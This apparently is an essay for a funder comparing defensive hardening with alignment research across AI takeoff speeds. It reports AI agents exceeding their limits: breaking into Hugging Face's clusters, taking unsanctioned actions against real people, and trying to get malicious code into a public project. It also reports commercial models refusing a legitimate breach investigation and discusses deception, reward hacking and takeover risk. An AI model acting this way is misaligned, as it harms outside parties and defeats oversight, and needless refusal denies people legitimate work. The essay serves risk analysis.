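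*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power they used during the attack, so each doubling added roughly the same amount of progress. If that carries over to real networks, a defence that adds even a few steps of similar difficulty could multiply the attacker's computing bill. Better models would then reduce this advantage, as the jump from 16 steps to 22 illustrates.

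Slower progress also gives people time to learn from early incidents. Brian Jackson of RAND, a research organisation, expects frequent AI accidents in many of the futures between abundance and extinction. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience matters more as incidents become more severe and spread more easily between systems. Most of the accidents he has in mind would fall well short of a catastrophe. A foundation concerned only with catastrophes should therefore not count all the savings he describes, but it can count what defenders learn from these accidents.

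However, what they learn goes out of date. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long it would take a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Two newer models then beat that trend. Even at the February rate, if a water utility took a year to act on a lesson, attackers' AI could by then handle tasks about six times as long. If the doubling time were two years, the tasks would be only 1.4 times as long. AISI's estimate is uncertain, since its set of tasks includes only six that take a human eight hours or more.

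In a slow takeoff, defenders should have AI of roughly the same quality as attackers, because no single system gets far ahead of the rest. Defenders may even get it earlier, since a leading company can give a new model to hospitals and software developers before releasing it to everyone, which lets them fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. That head start disappears if the attacker is the company's own unreleased model.

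### Real targets in July 2026

This happened to Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke in. Over a weekend, the agents moved through several of the company's internal computer clusters. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, and confirmed that its published software was clean. It had not yet determined whether they had reached customers' data.

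Hugging Face's own AI detected the breach by linking warning signs that could have been lost among everyday alerts. Other AI systems then worked through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. So AI helped the defenders keep up, but only after the intruders were inside.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this as a drawback of restricting access, but it also suggests that organisations could make a cheap improvement by having a suitable model ready before they need it.

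AISI had a similar incident later that month. Its staff ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with live internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that agents aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused to accept it.

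AISI found no harm in the outside world. It stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the behaviour, which had begun three days earlier. It also admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One careful maintainer is a weak basis for confidence, especially if agents can approach thousands of projects and every maintainer has to be careful every time. Suppose, with invented figures, that maintainers reject malicious code 99 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed is then about 63 per cent.

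Neither the Hugging Face breach nor AISI's incident was misuse, and both arose under test conditions that ordinary users do not have. They are still useful evidence about hardening, because the maintainer and the people at Hugging Face had to deal with the attacks whatever the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies.

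### How much AI helps a biological attacker

Biological hardening protects against misuse whether or not the attacker has AI, but AI could make it more urgent by bringing dangerous work within reach of more people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial of its kind, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 novices a series of tasks; some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

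If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. The trial makes it very unlikely that those models could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but so few people succeeded that it cannot rule out that the models helped somewhat. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, so they could not later choose a measure that made the results look better.

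Results differ for work on paper or at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. AISI reported in December 2025 that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI's internal studies also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which seems to conflict with the trial.

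Most of these findings can be reconciled if AI has become good at telling people what to do, while doing it still takes practice, materials and equipment. The trial's models are also more than a year old, so its reassuring result may no longer apply. But if AI makes planning an attack easy before it makes the other steps easy, protection will have to depend more on those other steps. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend targeting them, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking who has access to dangerous materials.

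Screening will also need to improve. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents did better than the median human expert on a test of evading screening. A foundation that funded today's screening software and then stopped might get only a few years of protection.

### What individual defences have achieved

The clearest result for a defence comes from a month-long UK government exercise in which nine public bodies used leading AI models to search their published software for flaws, and people checked what the models found. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings, including some that could have let an outsider bypass a login or run their own code on a government service. The teams fixed every critical flaw and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

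The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. That is cheap, but it excludes the cost of the staff who checked and repaired the code, and other safeguards already covered some of the flaws. The teams also learned that AI flags possible flaws far faster than people can check them. More money for scanning would therefore achieve little in an organisation already behind on repairs, where the next pound should probably go to the people who test and install patches.

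Some defences do much less than a buyer might assume. When AISI ran AI agents against a test version of its own systems, every model found flaws worth fixing. But according to AISI, a basic commercial alerting system meant to warn staff about intruders flagged none of the agents' activity.

Simple physics is enough to estimate how much indoor air cleaning reduces the virus in a room's air. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate into a well-mixed room, the concentration settles at the release rate divided by the removal rate. Removing virus four times as fast, with filters, ventilation or germ-killing lamps, therefore cuts the concentration to a quarter. The effect on an epidemic is harder to establish, because people also infect each other at close range and in places without air cleaning.

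Vitalik's estimate that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4 depends heavily on coverage. Suppose infections fall in proportion to the amount of virus in the air, but the equipment reaches only the rooms where half of all infections happen. Those infections fall to a quarter and the rest are unchanged, leaving 62.5 per cent of the original total. Spread then falls by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. Cleaning the air in one classroom still protects the children in it, but a foundation that wants to stop an epidemic has to account for infections in the rooms the equipment won't reach.

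### From defences to catastrophic risk

Few studies measure how much a dollar of hardening lowers the risk of a catastrophe. The closest figure is the British one of £32 per finding, which is the cost of finding a flaw. To turn it into a reduction in risk, a funder would need to know how likely an attacker was to use that flaw, whether the attacker would have used another one instead, and how often such an attack leads to a disaster. The chance that a fixed flaw would have mattered could easily differ by a factor of a thousand between a public website and the controls of a power grid.

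Some of the missing numbers would be fairly easy to get. Researchers could run the same AI model against the same simulated network with and without a particular defence, and record how often it succeeded and what each attempt cost. Repeating the test with each new model would show how long the defence lasted. Biological defences are harder to test, because researchers can't release a dangerous virus to see whether air filters stop it. Trials could measure how much cleaner air reduces ordinary colds and flu, but funders would have to extrapolate from those results to a disease designed to spread.

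## How does takeoff speed change the value of alignment research?

Hardening does little against the fastest takeoffs and more in slower ones. The value of alignment research also depends on takeoff speed, which affects who else will fund it, what researchers can test, how long they have, and whether developers use the results. In the fastest takeoffs, money for alignment research can do almost as little as money for hardening measures such as air filters.

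### Who does the research

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that alignment researchers have a different job in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. His argument concerns the period just before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. It goes like this:

1. In a fast takeoff, AI is not yet a very big deal when AGI arrives. The danger of a takeover never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022.
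2. Most of the relevant research therefore comes from people who already worry about catastrophe.
3. In a slow takeoff, powerful systems spread through the economy before AGI. Many alignment failures show up in them while they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.
4. Companies want their products to work, so industry puts many people onto these failures.
5. Worried people should then look ahead, predict which parts of the problem industry will miss, and work on those.

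One of Shlegeris's examples is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer. He had come to think that companies would try the simple version without being urged to.

His conclusion was about which research to choose, but it also matters for funding. If a company would have done the same project a year later, a grant only makes it happen a year earlier. The marginal value of a typical alignment grant should therefore be lower in a slow takeoff, unless the funder is good at identifying research that companies won't do.

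The first step is out of date, because by 2026 companies were already doing a good deal of this work. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists studies of how teams of AI agents behave and of how to find flaws in a model's character before release. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduces flattery, political bias and some jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) with little human help. A fast takeoff that began now would start from this higher level of industry effort, so the gap between the two scenarios is narrower than it was when Shlegeris wrote.

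### The failures companies miss

Industry may also work on the wrong failures. A model trained on people's ratings of its answers learns to give answers that look good, which can mean hiding its mistakes. Companies fix the problems that customers notice and complain about, and the rest stay in the product. A slow takeoff could therefore produce plenty of industrial research without making the danger more obvious.

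Shlegeris's argument can still hold despite some of this. People notice when a product they use every day works slightly against them, and small disasters such as the Hugging Face break-in make the larger risk harder to dismiss. But a fix for one product may not help with the next. Engineers could make a self-driving car safe with many small patches, such as a built-in preference for looking at street signs, and learn almost nothing about aligning a more general system.

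Geoffrey Irving, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was later chief scientist at AISI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the leading companies do hardly any theoretical alignment research. He also thinks a safety researcher at one of them would usually achieve more in a government or a nonprofit, because so many already work at the companies. This fits Shlegeris's picture well, but Irving has an interest in the conclusion because he now helps run an organisation that does the neglected work and is hiring.

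### Time to test and time to use the results

A slow takeoff also makes alignment research more valuable, because researchers can test their ideas on realistic systems. It is still too early to test, for example, whether a long debate between very capable systems would lead a judge to the truth. Human debaters can argue for hours, but Irving says that today's models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges. In a slow takeoff, researchers might have years with systems that can debate well but cannot take over, whereas they might have only weeks in a fast one.

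Even with more testing, developers still have to move from systems that people can safely observe failing to systems whose failure would be a catastrophe. Irving expects behaviour to shift around that point, and he gives the example of Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained it fairly well to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but when they added poetry to its training, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he does not want developers to rely on that.

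Researchers also need calendar time, which extra staff can't fully replace. They have to refine an idea, test it, and persuade every developer who could build a dangerous system to use it. Kokotajlo's plan for a US–China agreement is partly an attempt to gain this time. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the agreement would delay superintelligence until around 2040 and make companies publish their training and alignment methods, which should speed up safety research.

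Companies may not use alignment research even after it is finished. Irving thinks the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, and companies in a race will be reluctant to pay for them. Suppose retraining a model with a better method takes three months. That is a sixteenth of a four-year takeoff but three-quarters of a four-month one, so a company that stopped to retrain during the faster takeoff would spend most of it falling behind its rivals.

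Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI to make AI safe. But none has committed a particular share of its AI labour to this, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, and competition might make it impossible to move that labour to safety work. A foundation that funds a new alignment method is therefore also betting that someone will pause AI development long enough to apply it.

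In the fastest case, alignment research begun today may be unfinished when takeoff starts, and people may have no time to apply the parts that are finished. Its value approaches zero for much the same reasons that the value of hardening does. A method that developers have already adopted keeps its value better, as does a finished stockpile of masks.

### Research at four dollars an hour

Alignment research might keep up with a fast takeoff if AI could do it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can find training methods that correct ten known failures:

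- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong
- complying with jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up. If a monitoring AI approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings and could build on each other's code.

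The score is based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. It is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic. They also beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

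For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

Anthropic says it views this "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence for a way of working in which AI finds promising methods and people refine them. The main reason is that the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents spent most of their time doing so. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that differed only through random noise, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value.

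For deception, the size of the agents' advantage depends heavily on the comparison. The agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' methods averaged 20 per cent. But the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a longer account of the study, Chen and colleagues report that the agents' methods also lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost capability missed these drops because it could reliably catch only those of more than about 11 to 13 points.

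Even with these reservations, the agents are strikingly cheaper than the researchers. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the computers that train the models, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

### What is left for people

Cheap agents make some human research a poor use of money. At $150 an hour, a researcher working 2,000 hours a year costs $300,000, which would buy 75,000 agent-hours. A foundation should hesitate to pay a human team to try one training method after another on a failure that already has good benchmarks. Companies can also run these agents themselves, which strengthens Shlegeris's point about work that will happen anyway.

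The agents still depended heavily on people. Runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than runs in which agents chose their own direction, but every agent could read the published human research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though this compares single runs. People had also chosen and checked the benchmarks, and an agent has nothing to optimise if nobody has worked out how to measure a failure.

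New ideas and new measurements could therefore become more valuable, because agents can try out each one so easily. This would help least in a fast takeoff, because some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and an experiment on them cannot finish in half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. However, when they had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, it closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit in about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The two models scored 156 and 158 on a general capability index, though, so this result is weak evidence about a takeoff in which each model is far ahead of the one before.

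A harder problem is that people may not notice when automated research is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

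Their other concern is how researchers combine evidence. If five tests each have a one-in-ten chance of passing a dangerous model, all five will pass it once in 100,000 times if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if the same blind spot causes all the errors. Agents built from the same model are likely to share blind spots, so more of their research could make people more confident without making the model being tested any safer.

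Most sciences correct such errors through later experiments, but in alignment, developers might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system. A slow takeoff would give people more time to check the agents' work first, while a fast one would force them to rely on checking methods already developed. That possibility makes research on those methods more valuable now, provided it succeeds in time.

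### The case for theory before takeoff

Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, wants to supply some of the missing research. Researchers from AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded it, and it has a grant of up to $160 million. Resolution argues that developers need good reasons to expect a superintelligence to be safe before they train it. It considers the companies' methods mostly reactive, because they fix failures as they appear but give little insight into when the fixes will stop working.

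Irving describes the aim as finding ways to "buy the future", meaning to learn now about systems that do not exist yet. Companies do this by experimenting on their most advanced models. Researchers can also design a small experiment to study an obstacle they expect to meet later, or write a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and work out whether a training method would be safe in that model. Only the mathematical approach needs no advanced system, so theorists can work on it before a takeoff, however short it turns out to be.

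Theorists look for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as quantities such as training time and data grow large enough. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for the neural networks behind current AI. Resolution does not expect to prove them for neural networks, but hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to meeting those assumptions.

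Experiments with people at OpenAI revealed an obstacle that any such proof would have to overcome. Two debaters argued about the answer to a physics problem before a judge who did not know it. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. Irving thinks the same problem could defeat any method in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, and says there is no good solution yet. Experiments found this problem first, which counts in favour of the companies' approach. Theory can help show how far the problem extends and whether a proposed remedy would still work with much stronger debaters.

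Resolution also thinks theory is easier to automate, because researchers can check a proof more reliably than they can judge whether an experiment matters. But a correct proof about the wrong mathematical model could still mislead, and choosing the model is the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Irving and Jacob Pfau co-wrote the Bowkis paper and helped found Resolution, so the paper's warning and Resolution's plan should not count as independent opinions.

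Other organisations make similar arguments. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that developers may adapt before misalignment becomes catastrophic, but that adopting more scalable methods further in advance would reduce the risk. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) wants guarantees that can be analysed before a system is deployed.

The timetable is the weakest part of the case. Irving's most likely date for superintelligence is two to three years away, and Resolution expects to need two years to reach 40 to 80 staff. It says that none of its lines of research is highly likely to succeed alone and that automation may not arrive in time. Even if the research produced a useful theorem, it would have to be tested in small experiments and then in trials at a company before it changed how anyone trained a model. Theory would therefore be most useful if takeoff were fast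 but still some years away, and would be harder to justify if a fast takeoff began next year.

### How the effects combine

An alignment grant makes a difference only if researchers finish in time, developers use the result, and nobody else would have produced it. The table below multiplies guessed probabilities for these three conditions. The first project addresses a failure that companies also want to fix, and the second addresses one they ignore.

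| Takeoff | Finished in time | Used | Not done by others: first project | Not done by others: second project | Chance of making a difference: first and second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 40% | 90% | 90% | 7% and 7% |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 60% | 90% | 18% and 27% |
| Slow | 90% | 80% | 15% | 90% | 11% and 65% |

On these guesses, the first project does the most good in a middling takeoff, and the second does far more good in a slow one. Shlegeris's argument therefore gives a funder a reason to choose neglected projects, but it does not show that alignment research as a whole loses value when takeoff is slow. A successful project may also prevent more harm in a fast takeoff, if catastrophe is more likely there to begin with. A funder who does not know the takeoff speed has to average over all three cases.

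The next table shows whether each effect raises or lowers the value of an extra dollar. "Evidence" means that observations of present-day AI support the direction of the effect but not its size. Slow takeoff has more "Evidence" entries because it would look most like the present.

| Effect | Fast (days to months) | Middling (one to two years) | Slow (several years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies do similar work anyway | Lowers slightly (argument) | Lowers (argument) | Lowers most, for failures customers notice (evidence) |
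| Researchers can test realistic systems | Little effect (argument) | Raises (argument) | Raises most (argument) |
| Researchers run out of time | Lowers most (argument) | Lowers (argument) | Little effect (argument) |
| Developers in a race ignore the results | Lowers most (argument) | Lowers (argument) | Lowers slightly (argument) |
| Cheap agents replace human work on measurable failures | Unclear, since agents may not keep up (argument) | Lowers (argument) | Lowers (evidence) |
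| Agents need human ideas and benchmarks | Raises, if ready before takeoff (argument) | Raises (argument) | Raises (evidence, partly from single runs) |
| Theory can start without advanced systems | Raises most, if developers can apply it in time (argument) | Raises (argument) | Raises slightly (argument) |

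## How can a funder compare the two when takeoff speed is unknown?

The foundation has to commit its $100 million before anyone knows whether a takeoff will last two months or five years, and the better purchase may depend on the answer. It can estimate what each kind of spending would achieve at each speed, then average the results, weighting each speed by its probability. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the exercise is mainly useful for finding out which guesses affect the comparison.

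### A model with three scenarios

Suppose the funder considers a fast, a middling and a slow takeoff, and gives each a scenario weight *p*, its probability. Each scenario needs three more numbers:

- *m*, the chance that a misaligned AI attempts a takeover
- *t*, the chance that such an attempt succeeds
- *u*, the chance of a catastrophe caused by misuse

The total risk is the sum over the scenarios of

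*p* × (*m* × *t* + *u*).

An AI has to attempt a takeover and then succeed, so the model multiplies *m* by *t*. An alignment research grant that lowers *m* by a small amount Δ*m* removes risk equal to the sum of *p* × *t* × Δ*m*. The reduction is multiplied by *t* because preventing an attempt that would have failed anyway removes no risk.

Hardening lowers *t* and *u*, so it reduces risk by the sum of *p* × (*m* × Δ*t* + Δ*u*) across scenarios. Making takeovers harder helps little in a scenario where no AI is likely to try one, but the full reduction in *u* still counts.

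These formulas leave out three effects. An AI that reliably refused to help terrorists would lower *u*, defences that deterred an AI from attacking would lower *m*, and money spent on one side changes what money on the other side is worth. The formulas are still accurate enough for small changes, and a billion dollars probably makes only a small change.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented. They follow the earlier arguments that, in a fast takeoff, hardening achieves nothing and alignment researchers have less time to finish their work.

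| | Fast | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario weight (*p*) | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of a takeover attempt (*m*) | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (*t*) | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| $1 billion of alignment research: fall in *m* | 0.4 points | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| $1 billion of hardening: fall in *t* | 0 | 1 point | 2 points |
| $1 billion of hardening: fall in *u* | 0 | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
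| Risk removed by alignment research in this scenario | 0.40 points | 0.24 points | 0.06 points |
| Risk removed by hardening in this scenario | 0 | 0.30 points | 0.50 points |

Hardening does less in the middling takeoff than in the slow one because institutions do not speed up along with technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a sped-up century in which the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

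Averaging the last two rows with the scenario weights gives the average reduction in risk from each option. A billion dollars of hardening removes 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.27 percentage points of risk. The same sum spent on alignment research removes 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.234 points. Hardening removes more risk overall even though it removes none in the fast scenario, which accounts for about two-thirds of the takeover risk in the example.

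The example shows that hardening can be the better use of the next dollar even if it is worthless in a fast takeoff. The numbers are made up, so a gap of 0.036 points between them doesn't justify moving a billion dollars.

### What would reverse the result

If the funder raises the weight on a fast takeoff and keeps the weights on the other two scenarios in the ratio 4 to 3, alignment research comes out ahead once the fast-takeoff weight passes about 36 per cent. This break-even weight is more useful than the totals because a funder can check whether its own estimate is above or below it, but it changes a great deal when the other guesses change.

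| Change to the example | Alignment research does better once the weight on a fast takeoff passes |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Hardening lowers *t* by 0.1 points in a fast takeoff, instead of 0 | 38% |
| A misuse catastrophe counts as a tenth as bad as a takeover | 12% |
| Misuse does not count at all | 8% |
| Alignment research lowers *m* by 0.1 points in a fast takeoff, instead of 0.4 | 69% |
| Alignment research achieves nothing in a fast takeoff | No weight is high enough |

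The comparison depends heavily on whether alignment research can achieve anything in a fast takeoff. If researchers run out of time, or companies in a race ignore their results, the fast scenario no longer favours either option. People argue more about whether hardening is entirely or only nearly worthless against a superintelligence, but on these numbers that difference matters far less, moving the break-even weight by 2 percentage points.

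The example also treats a misuse catastrophe as being as bad as a takeover. If it is *w* times as bad, hardening removes 0.14 + 0.13*w* points, compared with 0.234 for alignment research. Hardening therefore removes more than alignment research only if *w* is above about 0.72.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a takeover would kill everyone, while a typical misuse catastrophe would kill one person in ten and society would then recover. Someone who counts only the people alive at the time would set *w* at 0.1. Someone who also cares about future generations would probably set it lower, because the survivors of a misuse catastrophe could have descendants.

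The harm from some misuse might be permanent, though. Chan and colleagues warn that once AI runs key functions of a state, a ruler would need fewer people's cooperation to seize and keep power. A permanent dictatorship could be nearly as bad as an AI takeover, but patched software and pathogen detectors would do little to prevent it. Hardening works best against misuse such as engineered outbreaks and attacks on power grids, which are mostly recoverable. A funder should therefore be wary of using the worst kind of misuse to justify a high *w* and then spending the money on defenses, such as air filters, that would do little to prevent it.

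Diminishing returns can make splitting the money better than funding only one side. Suppose each additional billion dollars spent on either side reduces risk by a fifth less than the previous billion spent there. A funder with $3 billion would then do best to put $2 billion into hardening and $1 billion into alignment research, which would remove 0.72 points of risk. Putting everything into hardening would remove 0.66 points, and putting everything into alignment research would remove 0.57.

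This is a reason for the whole field to spread its money, but it may not apply to a single grant-maker. If returns fell smoothly at the same rate, hardening would stay ahead for roughly the first $640 million. The foundation has $100 million, so on these numbers it should give all of it to hardening and leave larger funders to balance spending between the two.

### The start date is not the speed

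Most published forecasts give a date for some milestone in AI research, so a funder can't use them as scenario weights. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of 60 per cent or more that an AI system will be able to build its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that Ajeya Cotra gives a 10 per cent chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2026, and that OpenAI aims for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

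These timelines are estimates of when a takeoff might begin. Someone could accept all of them and still expect the takeoff itself to last five years.

In the model, takeoff speed determines the scenario weights, while the start date mostly affects how much a billion dollars can achieve. A later start gives both kinds of project longer to finish, so the same money should buy larger falls in *m*, *t* and *u*. A forecast that "AI will automate AI research by 2028" concerns the start date, so it is a reason to lower the estimates of those falls rather than to raise the weight on a fast takeoff.

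Some forecasts combine the question of when AI research will be automated with the question of how much automation will speed it up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study that METR ran in August 2025. It asked how likely a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, was by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. A forecaster could answer 8 per cent because they expect automation to come late, or because they expect it to speed up progress only a little. A funder deciding how much weight to give a fast takeoff can learn a lot from the second reason but nothing from the first.

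The date and speed of takeoff may also be related, but it is hard to say in which direction. An early start would suggest that AI is very good at improving itself, which could make takeoff fast, but a late start could also lead to a fast takeoff because companies would have far more chips and could run many more AI researchers at once.

### Has AI progress started to feed itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask whether AI could keep its own progress accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

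- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. They set it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capabilities to algorithms is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.
- The response of research to capabilities is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index. Almost no direct evidence exists for this one.

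The third number therefore has to be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. The best Claude model has since gained 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers now report getting four times as much done. That works out to about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is below the 15 per cent threshold. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

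Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true rate may be lower still. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent jump. If the gain went from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, the current rate would be 19 per cent. They believe that the rate is rising and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research effort at 1, while Chan and colleagues cite a range of 1.2 to 1.9 for roughly the same quantity. Using that range in the formula lowers the threshold to between 8 and 13 per cent, a range that includes the estimate of 9 per cent. This is only a rough check because the definitions may not match exactly, but the claim that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining seems to depend on one rounded number. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached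 the threshold, and add that newer systems are probably getting close.

Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic says it used its own models to make these ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the results arrive. A company could give a quarter of its research to AI and still spend most of the year waiting for chips and training runs.

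### How long would the acceleration last?

Progress would speed up once the threshold is crossed, but the funder needs to know how far it would go and how quickly. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research organisation Forethought guess that once AI does all AI research, there is about a 60 per cent chance that software advances alone would pack more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would pack in more than ten years. For scale, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that about four years separated GPT-2, which wrote grammatical nonsense, from GPT-4, which could answer sophisticated questions about science and law.

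Ten years of progress in one year is the closest match to a fast takeoff, and three years of progress in one year is closer to a middling takeoff. Reading the forecast this way gives weights of 20 per cent fast, 40 per cent middling and 40 per cent slow. With those weights in the worked example, hardening removes 0.32 points of risk and alignment research removes 0.20. Hardening would then be the better choice as long as a misuse catastrophe was at least a quarter as bad as a takeover.

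The match is loose. One author has since accepted, in reply to a comment on the paper, that its simulations understate the uncertainty about how far software can improve. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions, which would raise the weight on a fast takeoff.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to lower that weight. Economists often model the feedback loop by making the rate of improvement proportional to the AI's ability, *A*, raised to some power *r*. When *r* is greater than 1, ability reaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this result depends on the formula. If the rate is instead proportional to *A* × log *A*, ability still grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity.

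The more practical part of Ord's paper is about generation time, the time an AI system takes to produce a better one that can start on the next. If that time stays fixed, the curve can't become vertical, however large each improvement is. Suppose the first cycle takes three months and each later cycle takes half as long as the last. Then any number of cycles fits into six months. If no cycle can take less than one month, only three finish in that time.

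Chan and colleagues say that large training runs can take three months or more, so a two-month takeoff would be too short for even one. AI would have to improve itself in some other way, perhaps by repeatedly adding to a model that has already been through its main training. Companies already do some of this, but nobody knows how much improvement it can produce. Even if Ord's argument is right, a takeoff could still be very dangerous, because it doesn't have to reach a mathematical infinity to outpace the people building defences. Three very large improvements in six months might be enough.

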